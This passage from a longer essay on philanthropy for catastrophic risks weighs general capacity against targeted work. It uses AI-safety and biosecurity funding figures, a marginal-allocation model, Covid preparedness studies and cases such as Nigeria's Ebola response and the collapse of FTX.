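Giving by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is growing even faster from a low base. The foundation gave about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave about $41 million in 2025 and held a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*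 (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

Those grants cover much more than catastrophes. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divides the money among disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". The foundation has pledged a combined $25 billion to disease research and AI resilience but has not said how much each will get. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants within a few months of starting.

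| Kind of work | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Coefficient Giving | $157 million in 2025 |
| Independent research on AI alignment | The Alignment Project | More than £27 million in total by February 2026 |
| AI resilience | OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in its first grants |
| Epidemic preparedness | Pandemic Fund | $499.6 million in grants announced in February 2026 |
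| Research, field-building and careers across risks | Coefficient Giving | More than $400 million since the fund began |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, and most of the project's grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. Forecasting has no row of its own because funders often support it together with other subjects. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving invited applications for courses, fellowships and conferences on forecasting, biosecurity and several other subjects, according to CSDE's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026).

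The amounts can't be added together, since some cover one year and others the whole life of a fund. They also leave out what AI companies spend on making their own models safe, which Zaremba calls substantial. The funders' labels don't match the distinction between general and targeted work. Zaremba's resilience programme funds targeted research on keeping AI models under human control, as well as research on how AI affects young people. It also covers protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which would help against almost any airborne disease.

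If all funding for technical AI safety had tripled in 2025, as Coefficient Giving's did, an extra dollar would be worth a third as much as before, assuming logarithmic returns. But Berger also reports that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the field was now short of money and talented people rather than useful lines of research. The value of an extra dollar may therefore have fallen by much less than two thirds.

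Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding could reach $40 billion a year but depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. That sum is about 250 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. If even a tenth of it went to AI safety, Ord's description of targeted work as severely neglected would no longer fit that field, though it might still fit others.

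### Why governments spend too little

Future generations can't vote or buy things, as 80,000 Hours points out in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, so they have no say in today's budgets. But governments also spend too little on protecting current voters.

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), in which the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

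This gives politicians a reason to wait until after a disaster to spend money. A president who pays to strengthen houses against hurricanes gains no votes for it and may have left office when the hurricane comes, whereas sending cheques to people whose houses have collapsed gains votes at the next election. If the $15 figure applies to each extra dollar and returns are logarithmic, the government could spend 15 times as much on preparedness before an extra dollar prevented only a dollar of damage. This extrapolates well beyond the range of the data, but it suggests that the shortfall is large.

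Healy and Malhotra studied ordinary natural disasters in one country, so their figure can't be applied to extinction risks. The same incentive probably applies, though, and more strongly, since nobody has ever seen the disaster a government would be preventing. It affects general and targeted work alike, because voters are no more likely to thank a government for preventing a pandemic through a better health system than for preventing one through tighter rules on synthetic DNA.

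Voters are only one cause. Tyler John and William MacAskill, in a chapter of the essay collection *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), also blame uncertainty, bias and time inconsistency, which means making plans and then abandoning them when they require sacrifices. They propose research institutes inside government, formal assessments of how laws will affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber to represent future generations.

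Work on these institutions can cost very little. According to Cargill and John, a group for future generations in the British Parliament gained 75 parliamentarians as members with only one year of full-time staff work. They credit the group with helping to draft a bill on the well-being of future generations and with pushing Parliament to set up a committee on risk planning. This may overstate the group's influence, because one of its coordinators wrote the chapter and other people also wanted the committee. But even if the group deserves only a tenth of the credit, one extra employee in a school system would probably make less difference.

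### What stronger health systems might be worth

Health systems are a large form of general capacity. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion over a century to strengthen human and animal health systems around the world. They assumed that this would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its value, for example from 2% to 1.98%.

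They also assumed that humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with a population of 10 billion, which comes to 10¹⁶ years of life. If p is the risk of extinction over the century, the cost of saving one year of life is

$250 billion / (p × 0.01 × 10¹⁶)

Their estimates of p ranged from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. The cost per year of life is about $1,500 at the lowest estimate of p and 12.5 cents at the highest.

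For comparison, saving a life for $5,500 costs about $90 per year of life if the person lives another 60 years. Stronger health systems are better value than that if p is above about 1 in 37,000, even if they never stop an ordinary epidemic. If they do stop some, they are better value still.

The result depends much more on the length of the future than on the cost of the programme. If the future lasts only a thousand years, as Thorstad's argument about background risk suggests it might, every estimate of the cost per year of life rises a thousandfold. Even with the highest estimate of risk, the cost is then $125, slightly worse than the benchmark. The programme might also achieve less than the assumed 1% reduction, because an engineered virus could spread even through countries with excellent hospitals.

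Health systems can be better value than ordinary charity without being better value than targeted work. If $5 billion of protective masks and air filters could cut the same risk by 1%, they would be 50 times as good per dollar as health systems at preventing extinction, though worse at treating malaria. Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, has a plan with four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, systems that detect any pathogen, and fast development of drugs and vaccines. All four could help against viruses nobody has seen yet, but they are much narrower than a health system.

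### Deriving the split

Coefficient Giving has usually tried to make the last dollar in each of its funds do about the same amount of good. If the last dollar did more good in one fund than in the others, the organisation could achieve more by moving money into that fund. If returns are logarithmic, this principle determines exactly how to split a budget.

Let w be the weight of an option, which measures how much good each doubling of effort does. Let e be the effort other people already make and s the amount the donor adds. The benefit is w × ln(e + s), so one more unit adds

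w / (e + s)

The donor starts with the option with the highest marginal value. As money goes in, that value falls until it equals that of the next-best option, and the donor then funds both. When the budget runs out, all the funded options have the same marginal value, and no unfunded option has a higher one.

Call this common value λ. Total effort on each funded option is then w/λ. If B is the budget, W the combined weight of the funded options and E the existing effort on them, adding up the totals gives B + E = W/λ, or

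λ = W / (B + E)

The amount to spend on each funded option is w/λ − e. Here is an example with a budget of 1 and invented weights.

| Option | Weight | Existing effort | Value of the first unit | Donor's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded capacity, such as schools | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Targeted work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Neglected capacity, such as forecasting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

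The last two options start with equal marginal values, so the donor funds both from the beginning. Their combined weight is 1.5, and the budget plus existing effort is 2.5, so λ is 0.6. Total effort on targeted work should be 1/0.6, or 1.67, of which 1 already exists. The donor adds the other two thirds and gives the remaining third of the budget to neglected capacity. Crowded capacity gets nothing because its first unit would add only 0.01, even though its weight is 100 times that of targeted work.

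In this example, the split also depends on how the donor categorizes the work. If the donor treated all general capacity as one option, that option would have a weight of 100.5 and existing effort of 10,000.5. Its marginal value would be about 0.01, and the whole budget would go to targeted work. Donors make this mistake if they use Ord's argument to reject every kind of broad work.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger arrives before the neglected capacity is ready. That halves the capacity's weight to 0.25, so its first unit is worth 0.5. If the donor spends the whole budget on targeted work, the last unit there is worth 1/(1 + 1), also 0.5. Moving money to neglected capacity would therefore gain nothing, and its share falls from a third to zero. With a 75% chance of the capacity being ready in time, its share would be 18%.

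This assumes that the targeted work is ready at once. If it is as likely as the general work to come too late, both weights fall by half and the original split is still best. The comparison depends on which work will be ready sooner, and a technical project against one danger may well take ten years while a training scheme takes three.

Although the fall to zero is sudden, a donor who gets the split wrong loses little. One who keeps giving a third to neglected capacity in the 50% case gets about 8% less benefit than with the best split, and one who gives it nothing when it is certain to be ready loses about 10%. A donor who spends everything on crowded capacity loses about 99%. So avoiding crowded fields matters far more than finding the exact split between two neglected ones.

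### Larger budgets

The best split also changes with the size of the budget. In the 50% case, neglected capacity gets nothing from a budget of 1, but 10% of a budget of 2 and 18% of a budget of 10. A small donor may therefore be right to fund only one option, while a large foundation with the same beliefs funds both.

With the original weights, crowded capacity starts to receive money when the budget passes 148.5. At a budget of 1,000 it receives 84%, because the donor has used up the best opportunities in the smaller fields. A funder that spends on that scale, such as a government, can therefore have good reason to spend most of its money on schools and hospitals while advising private donors not to fund them.

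If the budget is large enough to fund every option, total effort on each ends up in proportion to its weight. Ord used a similar rule, which he called the principle of proportionality, in *The Precipice*. When people have no idea which risks are more tractable, an ideal world would divide its resources between existential risks in proportion to how much each contributes to total existential risk. Ord advised individuals to help bring actual spending closer to the ideal division.

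Weiler and her co-authors objected that Ord gave no proof of this principle, but it follows from the formula above if returns are logarithmic and each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of every risk. Their stronger objection was that people often do know something about tractability, because scientists understand how pandemics spread much better than how advanced AI might go wrong. If doubling the effort on pandemics removes twice as large a fraction of that risk, the weight on pandemics should double too.

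They suggested funding resilience up to an acceptable level first, then reducing specific risks, and adjusting both as new evidence comes in. For resilience, they had in mind supplies of food, water and medicine, and whatever people would need to rebuild afterwards. But they didn't define the acceptable level. Under the marginal rule, it is the point where the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, which may come well before a society is safe if the remaining work is very expensive.

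### Capacity that feeds targeted work

The formula adds up the options' benefits as if they were independent, but some general capacity makes targeted work more productive. For example, in 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The first cohort under its present format had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and it reports that more than 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security.

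Most of the value of that grant lies in later targeted research, so it would make no sense to count it as a rival to research. However, Berger chose MATS as one of his best examples, and some of the students would have entered the field anyway. The programme accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and those it accepts are presumably among the most able and determined. It also builds capacity for only one field, and most of its students would have to retrain to work on pandemics.

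The formula still works for some such connections. If the value of research depends on money multiplied by the number of good researchers, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a donor can treat the two as separate options. The formula fails when the two are needed in fixed proportions. If a laboratory has money for ten researchers but can find only two, more money doesn't help, so the donor should pay for training until more people are available.

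Smooth curves also describe some early grants poorly. Berger writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less created an organisation. There had been nothing to fund until then, and the resulting grants were far better than the usual alternatives. Because this work takes a lot of staff time per dollar at first, he accepts that the organisation's AI giving may not grow much in 2026 if its staff spend the year building groups that can use larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

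### How other funders react

Existing effort should include money that other people are about to spend, if it will arrive in time. In the original example, suppose another donor is certain to put 1 unit into targeted work next month. Existing effort on targeted work then counts as 2, and the best split reverses to one third for targeted work and two thirds for neglected capacity. A donor who ignored that grant would put twice as much into targeted work as they should.

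Other donors may also change their plans in response to a grant. If a foundation funds an AI safety laboratory that another donor would have funded, that donor can spend the money elsewhere, and the foundation has in effect paid for whatever the donor chooses next. The foundation may do more good by funding a project that nobody else would support.

Expecting more money later can be a reason to spend sooner. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving and its main funder are speeding up their global health grants because they expect many other donors to arrive in the next few years. They want to fund good opportunities now and create projects that those donors can expand. The same reasoning could favour building organisations and training people for work on existential risk before the money Stan describes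 arrives. But spending early would be a costly mistake if the stock-market listings disappointed and no one funded the new organisations.

### Comparative advantage

The formula also treats every donor's dollar as equally effective. Suppose two donors have half a unit each to spend on the last two options. One knows AI researchers well and gets twice the usual result from targeted work, and the other knows civil servants and gets twice the usual result from building capacity. If each follows the two-thirds and one-third split, their combined effort comes to 1 on targeted work and 0.5 on capacity. If each spends everything on what they do best, the totals are 1 and 1, which doubles capacity without reducing targeted work.

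OpenAI made a similar point when it gave money to the Alignment Project. It argued that AI companies are especially well placed to do research that needs their largest models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can try ideas that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it would like to do much of the research itself, but the division of labour is sensible if the outsiders have enough money and access. A health ministry can order hospitals to share data during an epidemic, which neither a company nor a charity can do, so the ministry may be right to spend nearly all its budget on general capacity even when the best split for the world gives that work only a third.

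## Whether general capacity helps when a particular disaster comes

A health ministry that puts most of its budget into general capacity relies on laboratories, plans and trained staff to work against whatever disease arrives. Covid-19 has been the largest test of whether they do. Researchers had scored almost every country's preparedness only weeks before the first known cases, so we can check whether the countries with higher scores did better.

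### The scores before the pandemic

The scores come from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released in October 2019. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country in six categories. Five cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients and keeping international commitments. The sixth, the "risk environment", includes political stability, inequality, infrastructure and how well the government works. Nobody knew about the new virus when the index came out, so it is a reasonable measure of general capacity against epidemics.

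The average score on the Global Health Security (GHS) Index was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first of 195 countries with 83.5. The GHS Index's country profile, *United States*, gives it 98.2 for detection and 100 for emergency planning, but 0 for exercising its response plans. NTI's *Risky Business* later pointed out that the index used public information about national capacities, and so left out testing and reporting by individual states.

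### Preparedness, infections and trust

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared COVID-19 infection rates and deaths per infection across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and deaths per infection for factors such as age, body weight and smoking. Then they tested whether the remaining differences between countries were related to any of 28 features that governments can influence.

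Neither the index nor the World Health Organization's preparedness assessments had any meaningful link with infections or deaths per infection. Hospital beds and health spending were no better as predictors. But countries where more people said that most people can be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government. If these links are causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections (range 24% to 51%). Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13% (range 6% to 18%).

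Trust had no clear link with deaths per infection. This makes sense if trust mainly affects whether people follow advice to keep apart, rather than how well hospitals treat patients. Among countries rich enough to get vaccines easily, the more trusting ones also vaccinated more people.

This kind of comparison can't establish causes. Trust between people is closely related to low inequality and low corruption, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each feature separately, so any of the three could be the cause. The infection figures are also very rough. The estimate for Afghanistan was 988 infections per 1,000 people (range 507 to 1,111). Errors that large could easily hide a moderate benefit from preparedness.

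### A reanalysis of deaths

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a different conclusion from 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because many countries missed most of their Covid deaths. They also allowed for age, since the virus was far more dangerous to old people and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations. For each country they calculated

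ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US Covid death rate at age i × population of age i)

A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many excess deaths as it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid at the American rate. Better-prepared countries had slightly higher death rates before the age adjustment (a correlation of 0.11) but clearly lower ones after it (−0.39).

The table shows the results when Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income. It gives the change in excess deaths associated with a 5-point higher score, per 100 deaths expected at American rates.

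| Score | Change per 5 points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | −21 | −37 to −6 |
| Prevention | −11 | −22 to 0 |
| Detection | −9 | −19 to 0 |
| Rapid response | −19 | −36 to −1 |
| Health system | −10 | −23 to +2 |
| International commitments | −17 | −33 to −1 |
| Risk environment | −30 | −46 to −15 |

The world's average ratio was 1.79, or 179 excess deaths for every 100 expected. If the link is causal, a country at that average would have had about 23% fewer excess deaths with a score 10 points higher. This is a large benefit, and the biggest part seems to come from good government and social conditions rather than anything specifically medical. The United States fits this pattern, since it had the highest overall score but ranked only 30th among 57 high-income countries for risk environment and 41st for its death ratio.

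Bollyky and colleagues had also adjusted for age and unreported deaths, so those adjustments alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. The studies also measured different outcomes and differed in their other adjustments, which probably explains some of the disagreement. More seriously, the later result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared, and only the risk environment score still predicted lower mortality.

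The estimates differ most for countries that scored below 40, where the Seattle figures are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Many of these countries don't register most deaths, so all three groups had to rely on statistical models. Preparedness looks useful if the extra deaths in the higher estimates really happened, and irrelevant otherwise. Ledesma and colleagues prefer the higher figures because the other two sets rely more on reported deaths, and a study of bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many Covid deaths as the official count. Their argument is reasonable, but several of them work at NTI, which helped create the index.

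Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries also counted their infections and deaths more completely. This makes preparedness look harmful in raw data. The timing of a study matters too. According to Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, higher scores in the main European Union countries and Britain went with more reported deaths early in the pandemic but with fewer by July 2021.

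### Preparedness or wealth

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the problem with missing deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group.

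The advanced economies scored about 58 on average and the emerging ones about 47. The advanced economies also had fewer excess deaths, so the combined data would show a link between score and deaths even if the score made no difference within either group. But each group contains fewer countries with more similar scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect. In the 2021 data, early detection and the risk environment were the only categories clearly related to mortality. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where an extra laboratory may matter more.

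Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, examined whether health systems kept providing routine care by comparing changes in childhood vaccination in 191 countries before and after the pandemic began. Average coverage fell by about 0.4 percentage points in the 22 countries that scored at least 57 for global health security, compared with 3.3 points in the others. After adjustment for income and region, the high-scoring countries' advantage was only 0.9 points a year.

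Comparing changes is better than comparing levels because it removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. But Headley and colleagues chose the cutoff of 57 by trying every score until a benefit appeared, which makes a chance result more likely. Also, 19 of the 22 countries were rich. Together, these studies suggest that general capacity helped somewhat during Covid-19, and that competent government mattered more than the items on a preparedness checklist.

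### Deciding to use it

A government can have excellent laboratories and still respond badly. In the United States, early rules delayed the use of new tests, and states followed different strategies.

Five places clearly tried to keep Covid-19 out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) estimates that their excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 averaged −2.1 per 100,000 people, slightly fewer deaths than normal, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. Some of the gap is due to geography, since four of the five are islands, and islands generally had about a third of the excess mortality of other countries. The figures also end a year before China gave up its policy and the virus spread rapidly there.

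Existing capacity made this strategy easier to carry out. Taiwan had built an extensive public health system before the pandemic, which helped it screen and isolate people early enough to avoid lockdowns. Singapore had learned from the SARS epidemic of 2003, although it could barely control the spread in the dormitories where foreign workers lived. But capacity didn't determine whether a country chose this strategy, and many countries with higher scores on the index never tried to eliminate the virus.

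### Nigeria's polio centre and Ebola

Capacity built to fight one disease can turn out to be useful more generally. Nigeria's government set up an emergency operations centre in October 2012 to finish eradicating polio. *The Public Health Legacy of Polio Eradication in Africa* reports that government bodies, United Nations agencies and charities had until then each run parts of the programme in relative isolation. The centre brought them together in one place under government leadership, with the equipment to analyse data as they came in. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* reports that Nigeria's cases of wild polio fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015. In 2016, however, health workers found that the virus had been spreading undetected.

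On 20 July 2014 a traveller with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. The patient may have exposed 72 others at the airport and a hospital, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014). To stop Ebola, health workers have to find everyone who has been near a patient, check on them for three weeks and isolate anyone who falls ill. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes how the government relied on the polio programme's experience and infrastructure to do this. The outbreak reached a second large city, Port Harcourt, and some observers feared an urban catastrophe. But it ended after 20 cases and 8 deaths, according to *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria*, and the country was free of Ebola by 20 October.

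Polio and Ebola are very different diseases, but both responses needed clear leadership, up-to-date information and staff who could find particular people in crowded districts. Nigeria was also lucky that the first patient went to a hospital soon after landing, and Ebola is easier to trace than a virus that spreads through the air before people feel ill. Many who wrote about this success had worked for the organisations involved. The centre probably deserves much of the credit, though nobody can say how large the outbreak would have been without it.

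### A general technology for making vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Manufacturers can target a different virus by changing the instructions, while most of the production process stays the same.

Scientists in China released the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design three days later, and the first volunteer received an injection on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome appeared. The fastest any earlier vaccine had been developed was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

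Both vaccines depended on specific earlier research as well as general technology. From studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, researchers had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Without this discovery, the companies could still have made a vaccine quickly, but it might have worked less well. The same general technology did not provide a quick vaccine against HIV, which changes rapidly and which researchers had tried for decades to make a vaccine against without success.

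The design took days, while testing, manufacturing and approval took most of the year. A better design method would therefore have saved little time unless the later steps had also become faster. Many poor countries then waited much longer for doses. So a funder who wants vaccines quickly in the next pandemic should pay for vaccine technology, trial networks, factories, and research on the families of viruses that could cause a pandemic.

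### Drought in north-east Brazil

Farmers in north-east Brazil face drought every few years, which makes it easier to see how general and specific capacity depend on each other. Lemos, Lo and colleagues (2016) studied households there that rely on rain to grow their crops. They use "specific capacity" to mean ways of managing climate risks such as drought, while "generic capacity" includes income, education, health and political power. They argue that poor households need both. For example, a drought forecast does little for a farmer who can't afford different seed, and a farmer with more money may still lose the harvest if there is no water to buy.

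In earlier slides for the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), Lemos suggested that people may need a minimum of generic capacity before specific measures help them at all, and warned that relying too heavily on cash payments could make people complacent and crowd out other solutions. Both hypotheses are plausible, and together they imply that neither kind of capacity can fully replace the other.

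Irrigated farms in the state of Pernambuco are a more encouraging example. *Drought adaptation and development* (Herwehe and Scott, 2017) found that economic growth, government support and new technology had led to widespread and successful adaptation there during the drought of 2011 to 2013, the worst in half a century. Most of this adaptation was an unintended effect of growth and of support programmes with other purposes. But these farmers already irrigated their land, so they could fairly easily use extra money to make their water supply more secure. This is better evidence for combining the two kinds of capacity than for relying on general development alone.

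### When capacity transfers

In these cases, capacity transferred best when people were already using it, and daily use is probably better practice than an occasional drill. Nigeria's centre was running a large campaign when Ebola arrived, whereas the United States had full marks for planning and none for exercising its plans. The statistics only weakly support the idea that practice helps. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, a score 5 points higher for exercising plans went with 11 fewer excess deaths per 100 expected, but the estimate ranged from 29 fewer to 6 more. Few countries had exercised their plans much (the average score was 16.2), so there was little variation to learn from.

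General capacity also helps only if the new disaster requires some of the same actions as earlier ones, even if its cause is different. Britain's official Covid inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were mainly for influenza. Factories are also limited in what they can switch to making. *No Place to Hide?* notes that American car makers switched to fighter planes in the Second World War and that many companies began making disinfectant in 2020, but a semiconductor plant can't make vaccines. Before paying for general capacity, a funder could list several very different disasters and check which of the necessary tasks that capacity would help with in each.

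People also have to cooperate with whoever directs the response. Governments can't gain trust in the first week of an epidemic, but Bollyky and colleagues argue that they can build it during a crisis. In Liberia's Ebola epidemic, officials trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and look for patients. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams made people more willing to accept vaccine trials. These examples fit the results from Covid-19, although it is unclear whose trustworthiness matters most. After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found fewer deaths where the public had more confidence in the government, but no clear link between deaths and trust in medical advice. Trust can do harm if the advice is bad, so it is most valuable when the people in charge are competent.

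### From recoverable disasters to existential ones

Covid-19 had caused about 27 million excess deaths by June 2024, or roughly one person in 300. Researchers usually reserve the term "global catastrophe" for disasters that kill at least one in ten people. Institutions that coped well with Covid-19 could fail in a disaster that large, for reasons that smaller disasters rarely reveal.

A large enough disaster may leave no undamaged region to send help, and such help can be decisive. After the volcano Tambora erupted in 1815 and ruined harvests, Europe avoided famine only by importing food from Russia, according to *No Place to Hide?*. The effects of a disaster can also be out of proportion to the initial damage. Destroying around 30% of Japan's industrial capacity in the Second World War cut production by about 80%, because factories depend on one another. A health system that loses a tenth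 of its staff may manage with longer hours, but one that loses half may stop working altogether, especially if power stations are short of workers too.

Some capacities that help in one disaster can even make another worse. Digital systems help officials track an epidemic, but a country that depends on them is more vulnerable to a cyberattack on its electricity grid. When Russian attackers disrupted Ukraine's grid, engineers could switch to manual control partly because the grid was old. Modern equipment would raise a country's score on many measures of general capacity, but it could make recovering from such an attack harder.

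*No Place to Hide?* cites historical research on a larger shock, the cold period from about 536 to 556, which serves as a rough model for a nuclear winter. Societies with broad political participation and decentralised decision-making tended to do better. This is consistent with the importance of good government during Covid-19, but the evidence is thin, and those societies grew most of their own food instead of depending on worldwide trade.

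The evidence is therefore most relevant to the early stages of a disaster, when people can still stop it from spreading, and to engineered pandemics that behave like natural ones. We can learn much less from ordinary epidemics about feeding the survivors of a global catastrophe, and almost nothing about a misaligned AI.

Partial transfer weakens the case for general capacity but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example, where known and unlisted dangers each added up to a 5% risk, general capacity had to cut every risk by 3% to match work on the largest known danger. If it works only half as well against unlisted dangers, it has to cut the known ones by 4%, and if it doesn't work against unlisted dangers at all, by 6%. A funder who doubts that a programme would transfer can therefore still support it if it does enough against the known dangers.

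## Whether capacity lasts and whether it can do harm

Capacity helps in a disaster only if it still exists when the disaster comes. In 2006, when officials feared that bird flu might start to spread between people, California set aside $18.3 million for three mobile hospitals, according to the California Department of Finance's *California State Budget 2006-07* (2006). ABC7 News put the state's whole emergency stockpile, including the hospitals, at $166.5 million. The stockpile also held 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds, according to CalMatters.

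Maintaining all this cost $5.8 million a year, about 3.5% of the purchase price. In 2011, when the state had a large deficit, legislators of both parties agreed to stop paying. They saved about one dollar in every 22,000 of a $129 billion budget, and nobody had ever used the hospitals, according to a press investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020). The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011) had warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be almost useless, because staff would first have to test the equipment and update the medicines.

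When Covid-19 arrived, California released 21 million masks, some of them past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*. Many hospitals were rationing masks and rushing to rent ventilators. Maintaining the stockpile for nine years would have cost about $52 million, less than a third of its original price, though that might not have covered replacing every mask as it expired. California now requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply of protective equipment, which legislators can't cut to balance the budget.

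### How capacity disappears

Capacity can shrink without any decision to cut it, because skills fade and trained people leave. Someone who learns to resuscitate a patient loses much of the skill within a year without practice. If 15% of an emergency team leaves each year and nobody trains replacements, only 44% of the original members remain after five years. Teams that do similar work every day have less of this problem.

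Movements can keep their people and money but change their aims. The American charity March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after the vaccine succeeded, which was a sensible use of its fundraising network. Other changes would surprise the original supporters more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, at first wanted to speed up its arrival, according to a summary of Hagey (2025), *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Someone worried about AI might welcome that change, but a movement could just as easily shift from warning about superintelligence to speeding it up.

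*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* cites an estimate that a nation has a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year, which would give it an even chance of lasting about 140 years. A young movement has no territory or taxes, so it is probably less likely to last that long.

Money can vanish much faster. In early November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX couldn't repay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to work on existential risk. According to Cook and Corlouer's figures, the effective altruism movement lost more than half its wealth. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

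The FTX Future Fund, which gave away part of this fortune, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. Some organisations never received money they had planned to spend, and others had to return money they had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million.

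Under logarithmic returns, losing half the money removes only the value that the last doubling added. But this formula leaves out the damage FTX also did to the movement's reputation. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, counts Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial harms done by people who worked on catastrophic risks, though she still thinks these groups have done much more good than harm. Anyone who had trained on an FTX grant that summer kept the training, so spending some money on training early partly protects a movement against losing a donor.

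### Growth with a risk of total loss

A movement that grows by 15% a year looks like an excellent investment. If it also has a 10% chance each year of losing everything, its expected growth is much lower:

1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035

That is expected growth of 3.5% a year, less than the long-run return on shares. The movement has a 35% chance of surviving ten years and would then be four times its original size, so its expected size after ten years is only 1.4 times the original. It is more likely than not to collapse within seven years. Expected growth is negative if the yearly chance of collapse is above about 13%.

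A 10% yearly risk is high for an established charity, but it may be realistic for a group that depends on one donor. Partial losses matter too. A reader of *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* pointed out that two chances of losing half the money are roughly as bad as one chance of losing all of it.

In the earlier worked example, an hour of growth work done 25 years before a danger was worth almost 90 times as much as an hour of direct work. A 10% yearly risk of losing all the capacity reduces that to about six times. If it is also true that only one in ten attempts at growth succeeds, direct work is better however distant the danger is. The case for building capacity early therefore depends on keeping that capacity, and protecting an existing organisation may be worth more than founding another.

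### Economic growth and the time spent in danger

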